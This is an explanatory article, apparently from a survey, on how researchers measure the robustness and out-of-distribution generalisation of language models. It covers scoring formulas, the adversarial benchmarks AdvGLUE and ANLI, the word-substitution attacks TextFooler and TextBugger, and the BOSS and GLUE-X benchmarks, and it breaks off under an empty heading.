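# Testing the robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation of language models

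## What robustness tests measure and how they are scored

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. This lets it answer questions, translate and write code. Researchers compare language models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with correct answers and a rule for scoring. The most common score is *accuracy*, the share of items that a model answers correctly. Robustness tests take similar questions or tasks and change them. A model is *robust* to the extent that it maintains its performance when its inputs change in ways it should be able to handle.

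In a sentiment test, a model labels each review as positive or negative. Suppose one item is a film review: "The plot is thin, but I loved every minute." A second version has a typo: "but I lvoed every minute". A third item is a review of a kettle: "The lid feels cheap, but I would buy it again." Most readers would label all three positive. A model with 90% accuracy on film reviews might get only the first one right, and its accuracy score would not reveal this because it was measured only on correctly spelled film reviews.

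Changing a single word can make a model fail. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a review negative when it contained "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Small changes can also affect how models compare with each other. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ranked six models on standard benchmarks before and after a single harmless change to the text, and the order changed in 63% of cases.

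### Training data, test data and the gap between them

A model learns from *training data*, and its score comes from separate *test data*. In the classic set-up a researcher collects one pool of examples, splits it at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the assumption behind this formally. Let X be an input, Y its correct answer, and P(X, Y) the probability of meeting that pair. The examples are independent draws, and the training distribution equals the test distribution:

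$$P_{tr}(X,Y) = P_{te}(X,Y)$$

When the training and test data come from different distributions, there is a *distribution shift*, and a model that has only minimised its average error on the training examples may fail badly. Test data from the same source as the training data are called *in-distribution* (ID), and those from a different source are called *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and answer stays the same. For example, kettle reviews use different words from film reviews, but "I would buy it again" is praise in both. In a concept shift, that relationship changes, so "completely unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a kettle. Kumar and Mishra attribute much of the resulting drop in performance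 to shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In tests of whether one sentence contradicts another, for example, models learn to treat words such as "no" and "never" as signs of a contradiction, and they make mistakes when that pattern no longer holds.

No model performs well under every shift between training and test data. Yu and colleagues point out that generalisation is impossible when the test data bear no resemblance to the training data, and that even reasonable shifts are hard to handle all at once. A robustness score therefore means little unless we know which shift was tested.

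Test builders break the assumption on purpose, and they have several ways to do it:

- *Adversarial alteration.* A person or an algorithm searches for a change to the item that makes a model fail while the correct answer stays the same. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this to the sentences of a standard language-understanding benchmark.
- *Harmless rewording.* The tester adds typos, stray spaces or paraphrases without regard to how any model responds. Such a change is a *perturbation*. Romanou and colleagues count one as meaning-preserving when it leaves the expected answer alone and removes nothing that a reader needs to find it.
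- *Data from another source.* The task stays the same, but the items come from elsewhere, as with the kettle.
- *New kinds of task.* The model faces problems unlike the usual tests, as in BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of over 200 tasks.

The same typo can be an adversarial alteration or a harmless rewording, depending on how the tester chose it. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used attack algorithms to find damaging typos and synonyms, but their aim was to imitate the slips of ordinary users.

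### The conditions of a test

The text that a model receives is its *prompt*. In *zero-shot* testing, the prompt contains an instruction and the test item but no solved examples. In *few-shot* testing, it also contains a few solved examples. Zhu and colleagues write these inputs as [P, x] and [P, E, x], where P is the instruction, E the examples and x the item. Learning a task from the examples in the prompt is called *in-context learning*, and it does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training). *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on data for one task.

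A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It tends to raise accuracy, but it does not eliminate fragility. When Romanou and colleagues added typos, deleted small words and inserted spaces, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 2.79 percentage points without a chain of thought and by 2.38 with one.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, regard it as a general problem for robustness tests because large models are trained on so much text. It also makes the terms above harder to apply. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on film reviews knows that kettle reviews are out-of-distribution. But Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, concede that it is difficult to find data that are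 certainly out-of-distribution for a chatbot whose developer keeps the training data secret.

### Worst case and average case

The ChatGPT study of Wang and colleagues sets out two formal objectives, one for altered inputs and one for new sources. Both use a *loss*, a penalty for a wrong answer. The simplest loss is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. For altered inputs the objective is

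$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\; \ell[f(x+\delta),\,y]$$

For an item x with correct answer y, the worst-case loss of a model f is the highest loss that any permitted change δ, meaning one no larger than a limit ε, can produce. The best model is the one with the lowest average worst-case loss over all items. With the 0-or-1 loss, a model fails an item if it answers even one permitted version incorrectly.

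The notation comes from work on images, where δ is a small number added to each pixel. A number can't be added to a word, so Jia and colleagues instead gave each word a short list of similar words. They allowed any text made by keeping each word or swapping it for one on its list.

For new sources the objective is an average:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^{e}}\; \ell[f(x),\,y]$$

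Here e is one source of data, such as film reviews or kettle reviews, D^e is the data from it, and Q gives the weight of each source. The inner average is the model's loss on one source, and the outer one averages those losses across sources. An average can hide poor performance on one source. For example, a model with 92% accuracy on films, 85% on kettles and 45% on hotels averages 74%. Yu and colleagues note that some OOD datasets therefore focus on the group where the model does worst.

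Both formulas describe how to choose a model. A tester already has a finished model, so they estimate only the part to the right of the minimum.

Zhu and colleagues moved the alteration from the item to the instruction, and this changes the mathematics. One altered instruction P + δ has to serve every item in the dataset, so the maximum stands outside the sum:

$$\max_{\delta\in C}\; \sum_{(x,y)} \ell[f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y]$$

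C is the set of permitted changes. A single change δ from C, applied to every item, can never do more total damage than choosing the most damaging change for each item separately. A damaging δ is still more worrying in practice, because one badly typed instruction can spoil a whole batch of answers.

### Why a fixed adversarial set gives only an upper bound

Worst-case accuracy, which Jia and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of items that a model gets right in every permitted version. Nobody can measure it directly for long texts because there are too many versions to check. In their film-review data, the median review had 10^31. A test therefore tries only a few versions of each item. Trying more could turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass, so the measured accuracy is at least as high as the worst-case accuracy.

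Jia and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the share of reviews that a model labels correctly under every permitted word swap. They got the upper bound by running a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly combines and changes them to find one that the model mislabels. They got the lower bound by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values that each number inside the network could take over all permitted swaps. If every value in the final range gives the right label, no permitted swap can make the model mislabel that review.

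| Film-review model | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to be certifiable | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Trained on extra, randomly altered reviews | 35.2% | 0.3% |

The certifiable model's robust accuracy is known to within less than one percentage point, while the other model's could be almost anything up to 35.2%. Training for certification lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, compared with 89% after normal training. The models were also small networks built for one task, and Jia and colleagues left open whether the method could give useful bounds for translation. *PromptRobust* and *Brittlebench*, which test large language models, report only measured accuracy, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

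A fixed test set gives an even looser estimate of robustness when its alterations were designed for a different model. Zhu and colleagues found it too costly to attack GPT-4 directly, so they reused the prompts that had worked against ChatGPT. GPT-4's score fell by 8% on average, and ChatGPT's by 18%. GPT-4 may have been more robust, or the prompts may have worked less well on it because they were designed for ChatGPT, as Zhu and colleagues warn.

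Earlier research on defences against adversarial inputs often overstated their robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by running it on a version of the defended model that is deliberately built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails on this version, it is too weak to support any claim about the original model's robustness.

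Robustness scores are valid only if the alterations don't change the correct answer. If a swapped word turns a positive review negative but the label stays positive, a model that correctly answers "negative" is marked wrong. Such invalid items make a model look less robust than it is. *Adversarial GLUE*, by Wang and colleagues, cites one attack method for which more than a third of the altered sentences had wrong labels.

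### The scores

Suppose a model answers 90 of a test's 100 items correctly. The tester then alters every item, and the model gets 36 of those 90 wrong and 3 of the other 10 right. Let n be the number of items (100), C the number the model first answered correctly (90), L the number of correct answers lost (36) and G the number gained (3).

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C / n | 90 / 100 = 90% |
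| Adversarial accuracy | (C − L + G) / n | 57 / 100 = 57% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | L / C | 36 / 90 = 40% |
| Performance drop rate (PDR) | (L − G) / C | 33 / 90 = 36.7% |

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered items that the model answers correctly, and *adversarial accuracy* is the share it answers correctly after alteration. The adversarial accuracy of 57% includes three items that the model got wrong before the change, so it answered only 54 of the 100 items correctly in both versions. Accuracy would be 54% under the strict definition of Jia and colleagues, which requires a correct answer to every permitted version of an item, including the original.

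*ASR* is the share of a model's initially correct answers that become wrong when the items are altered. As printed, the formula in *Adversarial GLUE*, which Chang et al. (2023) repeat in their survey of evaluation methods, adds up one fraction per item and divides by zero wherever the model was wrong to begin with. The sensible reading is the ratio of two counts in the table. Kumar and Mishra also list ASR as a score for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety rules, but that score counts something different and is not comparable.

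*PDR* is the fall in score as a share of the clean score. Zhu and colleagues introduced it because a raw drop is hard to compare across tasks with different starting points. A fall from 90% to 57% and a fall from 60% to 27% are both 33 points, but the PDRs are 36.7% and 55%. Their general form is

$$PDR = 1 - \frac{\text{total score after alteration}}{\text{total clean score}}$$

The score can be accuracy, translation quality, or any other measure that adds up over items. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) applies the same ratio to adversarial prompts, and *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) uses it with plain accuracy.

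By the formulas in the table, PDR equals ASR minus G / C, which here is 40% minus 3.3%. PDR can therefore never exceed ASR, and it is negative when an alteration corrects more answers than it spoils. GPT-4 had an average PDR of −3% on one dataset in *PromptRobust*. Neither rate adjusts for correct guesses. On a test with two possible labels, a model that drops from 90% to 50% is doing no better than random guessing, yet its PDR is only 44%.

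Computing attack success rate (ASR) requires pairs of original and altered inputs. Tests on data from another source lack these pairs, since a review of a kettle, for example, is not an altered version of a film review. These tests instead report accuracy on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set and the gap between that and accuracy on the in-distribution (ID) set. The gap reflects both the model's trouble with unfamiliar material and any difference in how hard the two sets are.

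Some tests replace accuracy with the *F1 score*, which is more informative when one label is rare. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of items truly having that label that the model identifies. The score is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

### Consistency

*Output consistency* is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer under every wording, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the example, 54 items are right both times and 7 are wrong both times. With only two labels, two wrong answers to the same item must match, so consistency is 61%. With more labels, it could be anywhere from 54% to 61%.

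The strict definition is harder to meet when there are more wordings. Kumar and Mishra describe a more lenient measure, the consistency rate, which is the average share of answer pairs for the same item that agree. If nine of ten wordings produce one answer and the tenth produces another, the item fails the strict test, but 36 of its 45 pairs (80%) agree.

*Not What You Meant* (2026) reports the inverse of the strict measure, a flip rate. The test presents sets of logical rules in four logically equivalent orders and counts the cases in which a model's answer changes with the order. Three open models changed their answers in 54–67% of cases, and the frontier models did so in 0–15%.

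A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by labelling every review positive. Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and consistency in one objective, which is the sum of the loss on the original inputs, α times the loss on the altered inputs, and β times a measure of how much the model's outputs on the two differ. When β is zero, only correct answers count. As β increases, the objective increasingly favours a model that gives the same outputs for both, whether or not they are correct.

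## Adversarial GLUE: test sentences altered to mislead models

Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is a 2021 benchmark of 4,978 test items. Most are ordinary benchmark sentences that an algorithm altered until a language model mislabelled them. The benchmark includes items from two earlier projects, one that added distracting sentences to reading passages and one that paid people to write items that a model would get wrong.

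### Distracting sentences and human adversaries

SQuAD is a reading test of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with an answer that appears word for word in its paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign" so that the new sentence would not contradict the true answer. It then used grammar rules to combine the altered question with a stock fake answer, "Central Park", into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. If several versions remained,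 the program used the one that led the tested model to give the worst answer.

Across sixteen models, the average F1 score (here a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In Jia and Liang's analysis of four of these models' failures, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but much of that drop comes from taking the worst result over up to five versions, which gives a person more chances to make a mistake. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2% and the four models scored between 39% and 47%.

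Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, because the models treat two sentences with different meanings as if they were the same. Typos and synonyms exploit the reverse weakness, oversensitivity.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, asked people to write examples that would fool a model. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a context and a hypothesis and decides whether the context makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Each writer received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and immediately saw how the model labelled it. A writer who failed to fool the model could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. One writer, given a passage contrasting melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged ones, wrote "Melee weapons are good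 for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", a contradiction that the model labelled an entailment. Two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third broke ties.

The resulting dataset, ANLI, has three rounds. The first targeted BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers fine-tune for one task at a time. For the other two, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT, on the data collected so far and picked one at random as the target for each attempt.

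| ANLI round | Target model | Attempts that fooled it and passed the check | Average tries per passage | Target's accuracy on that round's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0% |
| 2 | RoBERTa copies | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa copies, further trained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% |

The target model scores 0% by design, because the test sets contain only items it got wrong. RoBERTa scores above zero because an item had to fool only one of its copies. Random guessing would score 33%.

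Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on rounds one, two and three. A version given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two rounds, so adding the contexts improved accuracy by less than three points on each.

The writers' methods changed as the target model changed. In a sample of 500 items per round, numerical reasoning, often about dates and ages, appeared in 38% of first-round items and 32% of second-round items, and it was rarer still in the third. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests this happened because writers converge on whatever is hard for the current model, and a model trained on the first round's data should have become better with numbers.

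### How the attacks choose their words

AdvGLUE takes its sentences from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. Wang and colleagues chose five of them: classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), deciding whether two questions are duplicates (QQP), deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and two inference tasks (MNLI and RTE). They applied 14 attack methods. Five alter words, and another five alter whole sentences, for instance by rephrasing them or appending a random web address or the words "and true is true". The remaining four supply items that people wrote or designed, including some from ANLI and the SQuAD experiment.

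TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with synonyms. It needs no access to the inside of a model, only the model's confidence in each label. To find the words that matter, it deletes them one at a time and records the effect:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here F_Y(X) is the model's confidence in the label Y for the text X, and X∖w is the text without the word w. If deleting "loved" from a review cuts the confidence in "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, and deleting "minute" cuts it only to 0.94, the attack starts with "loved". When a deletion changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label.

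The attack then works down the ranking, skipping words such as "the" and "when":

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, and any that take the sentence as a whole too far from its original meaning, as a separate sentence-comparison model measures it.
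3. If any remaining candidate changes the model's label, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning, and stops.
4. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word.

This attack cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. On single-sentence reviews, which offer less text to alter, it changed 16.7% of the words and cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%.

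*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) relies mainly on misspellings. Without access to the model's internals, the attack first finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then ranks their words by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence. For each important word, it tries several small edits and keeps the one that lowers confidence most. It can change "foolish" to "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish", or replace it with "silly". A reader can easily recognise the misspelled word, but a classifier with a fixed dictionary treats it as unknown and loses the information it carried. Wang and colleagues used only the spelling edits in Adversarial GLUE.

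### From altered sentence to test item

The word-changing attacks search for changes that fool a particular model. Since AdvGLUE was meant for models that did not yet exist, Wang and colleagues used surrogates: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas, all trained on GLUE. They kept an altered sentence only if it fooled all three surrogates, and they dropped any in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words.

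Five crowdworkers then labelled each surviving sentence. All of them had scored at least 85% in a qualifying round. A sentence entered the benchmark only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

In one retained item, the primitive force of a film "seems to bybble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". The original word was "bubble", and changing that one letter switched the surrogate models' label from positive to negative.

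Very few altered sentences passed every filter. The average attack success rate (ASR) before filtering was between 42% and 71%, depending on the task. If only the sentences that passed count as successes, no attack had an ASR above 11% on any task.

The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* attributes this to bad examples, stating that around 90% either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The breakdown in its appendix does not support that. The table shows what happens to every 100 successful word-level alterations as they pass through the filters, averaged over the five attacks.

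| Task | Failed to fool the other surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| MNLI | 41 | 39 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| RTE | 56 | 21 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| QNLI | 64 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| QQP | 51 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, more sentences were removed for failing to transfer between models than for any other reason, though such sentences may be valid. Annotators saw only about a fifth of the alterations. They rejected between 53% and 71% of those, which is still a poor result for attacks designed to preserve meaning. Typos passed the filters most often, and on MNLI 13% of TextBugger's successful alterations got through, compared with 2% of TextFooler's.

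The filters did not catch every flawed item. One retained pair of questions is labelled a duplicate although an attack had changed "influenced" to "infected", giving "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?" "Not a duplicate" would be a reasonable answer here. Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85–92% on the filtered items, but they calculated it by comparing one random annotator with the majority. On items where at least four of five annotators agree, that figure can hardly fall below 80%, so it is weak evidence of how well a new reader would do.

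Wang and colleagues did not apply the filters to 1,760 items, about a third of the test. These were the human-made items and those with an appended distraction, which they considered valid by definition or because crowdworkers had already checked them.

### The scores of 2021

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
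| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |

ELECTRA had the best score on GLUE and the second worst on AdvGLUE. The top five models on GLUE scored within three points of each other, but their AdvGLUE scores spanned nineteen points.

Many AdvGLUE items have no clean counterpart in GLUE, and some of the hardest were never GLUE sentences, so each drop in score doesn't measure only the effect of altering sentences. DeBERTa scored 74.9% on items with typos, 47.2% on those with distractions and 22.8% on the ANLI items. The overall score of 60.86 depends heavily on how many items of each type the benchmark contains.

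Wang and colleagues also tried three training methods intended to make models more robust. SMART, for example, penalises a model during training if small shifts in its internal representation of the words change its output. SMART raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score by 3.5 points and FreeLB raised it by 0.3, while InfoBERT lowered it by 4.2. SMART lowered BERT's score by 3.4 points.

### Why BERT scores below chance

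On SST-2, which has two labels, BERT scored 33%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The tested BERT was the same kind of model as the surrogates, but it was fine-tuned separately from a different random starting point.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 altered reviews, and the test keeps only the 200 that a surrogate model mislabels. A second copy of the model also mislabels 200 of the 1,000, and 140 of these are the same reviews because both copies were trained on the same data. The second copy labels 80% of all the altered reviews correctly, but only 60 of the 200 in the test, or 30%. Labelling by coin flip would still score about 50% on the test, because its errors are unrelated to the surrogate's.

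Selection of this kind applies to the filtered items and to ANLI, where the writers targeted BERT and RoBERTa directly. Other items push a model below chance by steering it towards one particular wrong answer. Each of the 57 items from the SQuAD experiment pairs a question with a sentence that resembles an answer but isn't one, and BERT got 10.5% of them right.

### Fixed tests and attacks fitted to each model

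*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of testing against adversarial inputs. A tester can give every model the same prepared dataset and report accuracy, or run a new attack on each model and report the attack success rate and the number of queries it took. AdvGLUE and ANLI are prepared datasets. The main objection to them is that their items may be far from the worst case for models other than those used to build them, as with reusing ChatGPT's prompts on GPT-4.

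The SQuAD experiment showed that the size of the problem depends on the attack. Besides grammatical distractions, Jia and Liang tested strings of ten words in any order, which a program had tuned by trial and error against one model's answer probabilities. BiDAF, a reading model of the time, scored 75.5% on unaltered paragraphs, 4.8% with strings tuned against BiDAF itself, and 57.1% with strings tuned against a different model, Match-LSTM. A fixed test built on Match-LSTM would have missed most of BiDAF's weakness. For the grammatical sentences, the two scores were much closer, at 34.3% and 40.3%.

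Wang and colleagues kept only the altered sentences that fooled all three surrogate models, which selected for alterations that work across models. But all three surrogates were BERT or RoBERTa models, so the filter could not establish that the sentences would also fool less closely related models.

A fixed set may also be unfair to the models used to build it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four ordinary test sets and used each of 18 models separately to remove the items that were easy for that model. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all models. On MNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model exceeded 45% after the most severe filtering. The models' ranking also became unstable. A model tested on a set filtered with its own base version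 typically fell several places and never rose. The remaining items were increasingly those on which human annotators had disagreed.

Wang and colleagues reply that ELECTRA, which was not used to build AdvGLUE, did worse than RoBERTa, which was. This is decent evidence that the items aren't hard only for the surrogates. RoBERTa also ranks fourth of six on both GLUE and AdvGLUE, so the table above shows no sign that it was penalised for being a surrogate, although six models are too few to rule this out. The four-of-five rule guards against the disputed labels that Phang and colleagues found. The objection about the worst case still stands, because an item that is hard for ELECTRA can be much easier than the hardest one that an attack on ELECTRA would find.

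Running the attack afresh on each model deals with that objection but raises others. The result depends on settings such as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. Jin and colleagues set this at 0.7, Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.8 for sentiment, and *BERT is Robust!* (2021) lists it as 0.5 for TextFooler. A lower minimum gives the attack more words to try, which raises the ASR even though the model hasn't changed. The attack can also take many queries. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per long film review, and it needs confidence scores, which a chatbot that returns only text does not supply.

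Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that companies update many leading models without announcing it, so two testers may not be attacking the same system. They also report that people still outperform automated searches at finding the worst inputs for large language models. They mostly discuss attempts to extract harmful content, where the definition of success is disputed, while successful attacks on sentiment classification are easy to count because each sentence has a label.

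In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept the complaints about standard benchmarks that led to adversarial ones. They argue that ordinary fixed test sets can address these complaints if they cover the relevant features of language, have consistent labels, contain enough items to detect small differences and discourage harmful biases. Such test sets would not depend on any one surrogate model, but they would not estimate worst-case accuracy, which is the purpose of an adversarial test.

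A fixed test set is better for comparing models because all models are tested on the same items. To show that a particular model is robust, researchers need to test it with a strong attack aimed at that model.

### Old items and new models

The AdvGLUE and ANLI scores above date from 2019 to 2021 and come from models many generations older than those of 2026. A high score from a current model would show that it has overcome weaknesses shared by BERT and its relatives, but it would not be a good guide to how badly a new attack could mislead the model.

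A high score may also reflect training on similar attacks rather than general robustness. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its score under the attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the stock fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, hardly better than before retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid certain names as answers. Developers can train on ANLI in the same way, since Nie and colleagues published it with more than 160,000 training examples. Even if developers don't do this deliberately, test examples may end up in a model's training data.

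AdvGLUE has some protection because its test labels are not public. To get a score on the full test, a developer has to upload the model to an evaluation server. Outside testers can't do this with a model offered only as an online service, so they have to use the public development set, which has 738 items, 81 of them for RTE. With only 81 items, a measured accuracy of 80% on RTE is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way. The development set has also been online since 2021, so models may have seen it in training. Both problems matter when interpreting ChatGPT's AdvGLUE scores from 2023, which a later section covers.

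Nie and colleagues expected that ANLI might saturate, and proposed collecting another round against whichever model was strongest at that point. This would make the test hard again, but the results would be less comparable with earlier ones because a different model would determine which items were included.

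## BOSS: models tested on data from other sources

BOSS is a 2023 benchmark that tests how well a model trained on text from one source does the same task on text from other sources, such as tweets, contracts and news stories. It has five tasks with four datasets each. One dataset per task supplies the training data and the in-distribution (ID) test, and the other three are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

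Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built BOSS because they thought earlier OOD tests were too easy. A standard pair in those tests was SST and IMDb, both collections of film reviews. They measured the similarity of datasets with SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. On a scale where a dataset scores 100 against itself, IMDb and SST score 84.62, so a model that keeps its accuracy between them has handled only a small shift.

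### Three selection rules

Yuan and colleagues chose their datasets by three rules:

1. The training dataset must be large and varied enough for a model to learn the task from it.
2. The test datasets must come from different sources and differ in meaning from the training data, as measured by SimCSE.
3. The shift must be hard, so a model fine-tuned on the training data must lose a lot of accuracy on the test data.

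| Task | Training source (ID) | Test sources (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon product reviews | DynaSent (sentences meant to fool models), SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (online comments) | AdvCivil (comments altered to mislead), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (machine-written text) |
| Natural language inference | MNLI (written and spoken English) | ANLI (adversarial), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (partly machine-written) |
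| Named entity recognition (finding and classifying names) | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal text), WNUT (social media) |
| Question answering from a passage | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdvQA (adversarial), NewsQA (CNN stories), SearchQA (quiz questions with search results) |

For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon reviews as the training source because they cover 29 kinds of product. They kept reviews with one, three or five stars, labelled them negative, neutral and positive, and sampled 10,000 of each for training. They then fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model with 738 million parameters, and ran it on the candidate test sets.

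| Test set | Accuracy of the Amazon-trained model | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90.94% | Yes (ID) |
| IMDb | 92.69% | No |
| SST | 75.16% | Yes |
| SemEval | 49.90% | Yes |
| DynaSent | 47.38% | Yes |

IMDb fails the third rule, since the model did better there than on Amazon itself. IMDb is also an easier test because it has only two labels, with no neutral reviews. Random guessing would score about 33% on the three-label sets, so the model was not far above chance on tweets.

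### What choosing by difficulty builds in

Yuan and colleagues included a test set in BOSS only if the model's score dropped by a large amount on it, so the drops in BOSS are poor evidence of how much accuracy a model typically loses on a new source. In toxicity detection, inference and question answering, the fine-tuned model scored higher on every candidate they rejected than on any test set they kept.

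Yuan and colleagues also put difficulty first when it conflicted with the similarity rule. SQuAD Shifts, which draws passages from sources such as Reddit and the New York Times, was the candidate least similar to SQuAD, at 42.83, but they left it out because the model still had an F1 score of 89.02 on it. They kept AdvQA, despite its similarity of 96.29, because people had written it to expose weaknesses in models trained on SQuAD, and the model scored only 51.19. These two cases suggest that distance in subject matter is a poor guide to how hard a shift will be.

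Selecting hard datasets makes sense because a test that models already pass can't show improvement. This makes BOSS a reasonable target for developers, but the fall from 91% to 50% on these datasets doesn't show how much performance normally drops between product reviews and other text.

Differences in labelling conventions can also look like a failure to generalise. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, as the usual assumption in OOD research. But the meaning of a label can change too. On Amazon, "neutral" means three stars, and a three-star review often mixes praise with complaints. A neutral tweet may express no opinion at all, like "The new phone goes on sale on Friday". A model that has learned the Amazon meaning could mislabel such tweets without misunderstanding them. The named-entity datasets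 had different label sets, so Yuan and colleagues had to convert labels, for example from WNUT's "group" to "organization".

### GLUE-X and the human baseline

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a similar benchmark, *GLUE-X*, without requiring a large drop in performance. They fine-tuned models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 popular or newly collected datasets with matching labels. On average, the models lost about 20% of their in-distribution score.

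The sentiment results are very different from those of BOSS. T5-large scored 95.41% on SST-2, the two-label version of SST, and averaged 93.83% across IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews. The score may have dropped so little because all of these datasets consist of reviews, or because none has a neutral label.

Yang and colleagues also had people label 1,000 items from each OOD dataset after seeing instructions and a few examples from the ID data.

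| | GLUE (ID) | GLUE-X (OOD) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.10 | 80.14 | 6.96 |
| ELECTRA-large, the best model | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.56 |

People lost almost half as many points as the model did. Harder items or different labelling conventions could explain that much of the model's drop, so only the rest suggests a weakness specific to the model.

CoLA, in which a model decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, accounts for nearly a third of ELECTRA-large's fall. The model's correlation score on this task dropped from 74.33 to 37.85. The out-of-distribution items come from school English exams, and the unacceptable ones are exam questions filled in with wrong answers, such as "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." This is arguably a contradictory reply rather than a grammatical error, so the exam items may test something slightly different from the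 original task.

### How ID and OOD scores move together

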